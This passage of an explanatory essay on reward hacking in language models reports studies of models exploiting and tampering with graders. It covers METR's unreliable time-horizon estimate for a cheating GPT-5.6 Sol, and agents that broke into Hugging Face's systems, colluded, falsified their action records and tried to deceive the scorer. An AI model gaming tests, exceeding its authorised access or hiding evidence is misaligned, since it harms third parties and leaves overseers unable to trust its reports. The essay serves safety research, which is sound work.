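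This is reward hacking but not wireheading in the narrow sense, because the checking program worked as written. The same is true of the two most common kinds of exploit. In 31 per cent of exploits, the model skipped required steps, often by inventing intermediate results, and in 24 per cent it took answers from files that happened to be near the task. Thaman has a separate category, tampering, for cases where a model changes the code or settings that evaluate it. Tampering is wireheading in the narrow sense, or at least an attempt at it, and it was one of the two most common kinds of exploit for four models, including o3 and R1-Zero.

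None of these models could increase its own reward, because Thaman tested finished models and did not train them on the results. Any tendency to tamper with a grader must therefore have existed before the test. Reinforcement learning is a likely source. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their architecture and original training, but R1-Zero's later training used reinforcement learning and V3's relied mainly on examples. V3 used exploits only 0.6 per cent of the time. The two models completed a similar share of tasks, 77.8 and 81.2 per cent, so a large difference in ability is unlikely to explain why V3 used exploits less often. Thaman acknowledges that other differences in their later training could explain it.

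Learning to exploit one kind of task can also change how a model behaves in others. Thaman summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to exploit coding tasks during production training and then, in some other tests, pretended to be aligned or took actions resembling sabotage. EleutherAI had difficulty getting Qwen 3 to carry cheating from one coding problem to another, which suggests that exploits don't always spread.

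Language models can exploit a task's reward without training on that task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of small gridworlds, built to test the safety of reinforcement learners, for language models. Leading models with no training on the gridworlds got high observed rewards but did badly on safety objectives that the reward left out. The paper adds that some behaviour that looked safe may have come from misunderstanding the task. Misunderstanding could presumably explain some of the unsafe behaviour too.

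Exploits become more common as honest work gets harder. Thaman also gave the models harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and the same opportunities to cheat. A successful honest solution typically took 23 operations instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, and even the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose, to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. The two Claude increases are too small to mean much by themselves, but no model's rate fell.

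Everitt and Hutter's argument that tampering wastes time depends on how much the agent could otherwise achieve in that time. In Thaman's tasks, cheating was often quicker than honest work. One o3 run copied a list of answers in two operations, while an honest solution would have taken about eight.

### An estimate that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also misleads people who use test scores to judge what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported finding many cases in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

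The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR (2026) tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

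| How METR counts an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures reliable. It relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

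METR was in a similar position to Everitt and Hutter's value learner, because it judged the model's ability by its scores and the model had corrupted some of them. If METR had accepted every score, it would have greatly overestimated the model without having done anything to mislead itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. At OpenAI's offices, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning, and they reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

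Several human decisions and mistakes made the attack possible. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness could not yield the flag. They estimated that these made up about 30 to 40 per cent of the total. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking, because it was testing hacking ability. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

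An agent with an impossible task can achieve nothing by honest work, so r<sub>task</sub> in the self-grading paper's condition is 0 and the advantage of manipulation is as large as it can be. The agents also had little else to do, and some could keep running for days.

Within hours, the models had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make a false success appear genuine. Some tried to replace the target with an easier one, while others tried to alter the record or interfere with the grading.

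As METR understands it, OpenAI never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. They instead spent days trying to deceive a scorer that would not have checked the evidence.

The attack grew out of this effort, as many of the agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. METR used AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in task solutions or other agents' records in 89. They classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 attackers and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the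 attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit that of an agent maximising its own score. Some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. One agreed to end its run early with much of its computing budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate the training.

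The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that might help them corrupt their score. Those systems were not part of the scorer, so the break-in was not wireheading by itself. The agents also tried to alter the record and the grading, which was an attempt at wireheading in the narrow sense. METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. As far as the evidence shows, the delusion function was still the identity, although hundreds of agents were trying to change it. Their target was also a test score, and METR's report does not establish that this score was used as a training reward.

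The mistakes explain how the agents could act and why honest work was useless to many of them, but did not themselves corrupt the score. The agents had to take many further steps, and they knew at least some of these were not allowed. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

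The source of this willingness is less clear. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so some of the behaviour may have been familiar to the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. Reinforcement would not rule out choice, since training may have made the agents inclined to attack graders while each agent still planned its own attack.

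### Common exploits and rare rewrites

Language models often exploit flawed graders. They did so in up to 13.9 per cent of Thaman's standard tests, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did so often enough in METR's tests that METR could not reliably measure its time horizon. The rate also depends on the task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten runs in which o3 had to speed up a program that trains a model. An automated judge classed all ten as reward hacking.

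There is much less evidence of models rewriting the reward itself. In the self-grading experiment, models set their own reward, but only because the researchers had connected the grade to it. In Thaman's tests, models tampered with evaluation code without such an arrangement, but they could not reach the final grader. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closest to rewriting the reward. They successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined. The falsifications METR found were small trials that were easy to spot, and OpenAI's scorer did not read the record anyway.

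These figures may understate how often models rewrite records or rewards, because the most successful cases would be the hardest to find. METR looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but can't rule them out. METR argues that agents good enough to erase all trace of their tampering would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. Thaman treats the measured exploit rates as lower bounds, since the rules that detect exploits may miss new ones.

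Protecting the grader seems to work against the common exploits. Thaman repeated the tests in an environment where models could see fewer files and could not change the parts that mattered to the evaluation. On average across the models, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases. The models completed almost the same share of tasks, 82.8 per cent, down from 83.2, so most did not need the exploits to succeed. Such measures would be less useful for ExploitGym's impossible tasks, which have no honest solution.

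### Evidence of intention

The fall in exploits after Thaman protected the grader is weak evidence about why the models had used them, because protection would reduce exploits whether the models had planned them or used them out of habit.

A more informative test would leave the exploit available but guarantee the model full marks and tell it so, like the guaranteed reward that would distinguish a robot with a plan from one with a habit. Thaman did not run this test. The Honest condition in the self-grading experiment cannot replace it, because the connection between grade and reward was removed during training. That condition shows which behaviour the reward had reinforced, but not what a trained model was trying to achieve.

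A model's reasoning, where people can read it, is more direct evidence. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning. One model that was supposed to speed up a program reasoned that it could improve the reported speed by changing the number of repetitions, without making the program much faster. It distinguished the measurement from the task and foresaw how its action would affect the measurement, which is close to the definition of deliberate delusion. In the o3 runs, the judge likewise had remarks such as "Real training is unnecessary for scoring" as evidence.

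Other rationales are weaker evidence that the model meant to corrupt its reward. A model that opened a nearby file because it expected to find the results there intended to open the file, but it may have seen this only as a sensible way to save time. Thaman found that models usually described their exploits as ordinary efficiency. The other 28 per cent of exploits had no stated rationale, but they may still have been deliberate, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its action.

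Written reasoning is also more trustworthy if nobody has trained the model to make it look good. OpenAI avoids training on its models' reasoning, and METR regards this as a safeguard because it gives models less reason to hide their intentions. The Hugging Face attackers seem to have reasoned quite openly. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read the reasoning. If later models show less misconduct in their reasoning, METR would not take this as proof of improvement, since those models might only have learned to evade detection.

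Cheating despite instructions not to is another possible sign of intention. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models in several scenarios, including a chess game and a threatened shutdown. It found that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it. METR had earlier tried several changes to the instructions for a task that involved speeding up a training program, and none reduced the cheating much. ExploitGym's instructions also ruled out any route to the flag except the specified weakness.

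Ignorance can't explain why a model breaks a rule it has understood, but the model may not have understood it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* raises the possibility that o3 simply misread the task. The other comparison found that the models' behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt, so a differently worded prohibition might have had more effect. Even if the model understood the rule, its persistence doesn't show whether it was following a plan or a habit. A robot that has learned to hit a shelf without understanding why would presumably keep hitting it after its owner told it to stop.

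Attempts at concealment are better evidence, because they depend on the model's prediction of what someone else will notice. METR mentions an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. The agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly tried to deceive the scorer and automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

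The strongest evidence that the agents acted deliberately is that they did not hand in the flags. An agent that submitted whatever scored well only out of habit should have submitted a flag as soon as it had one, for full marks. Many held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags, to keep the newcomers' records clean. The check did not exist, so no reward in that test could have taught them to avoid it.
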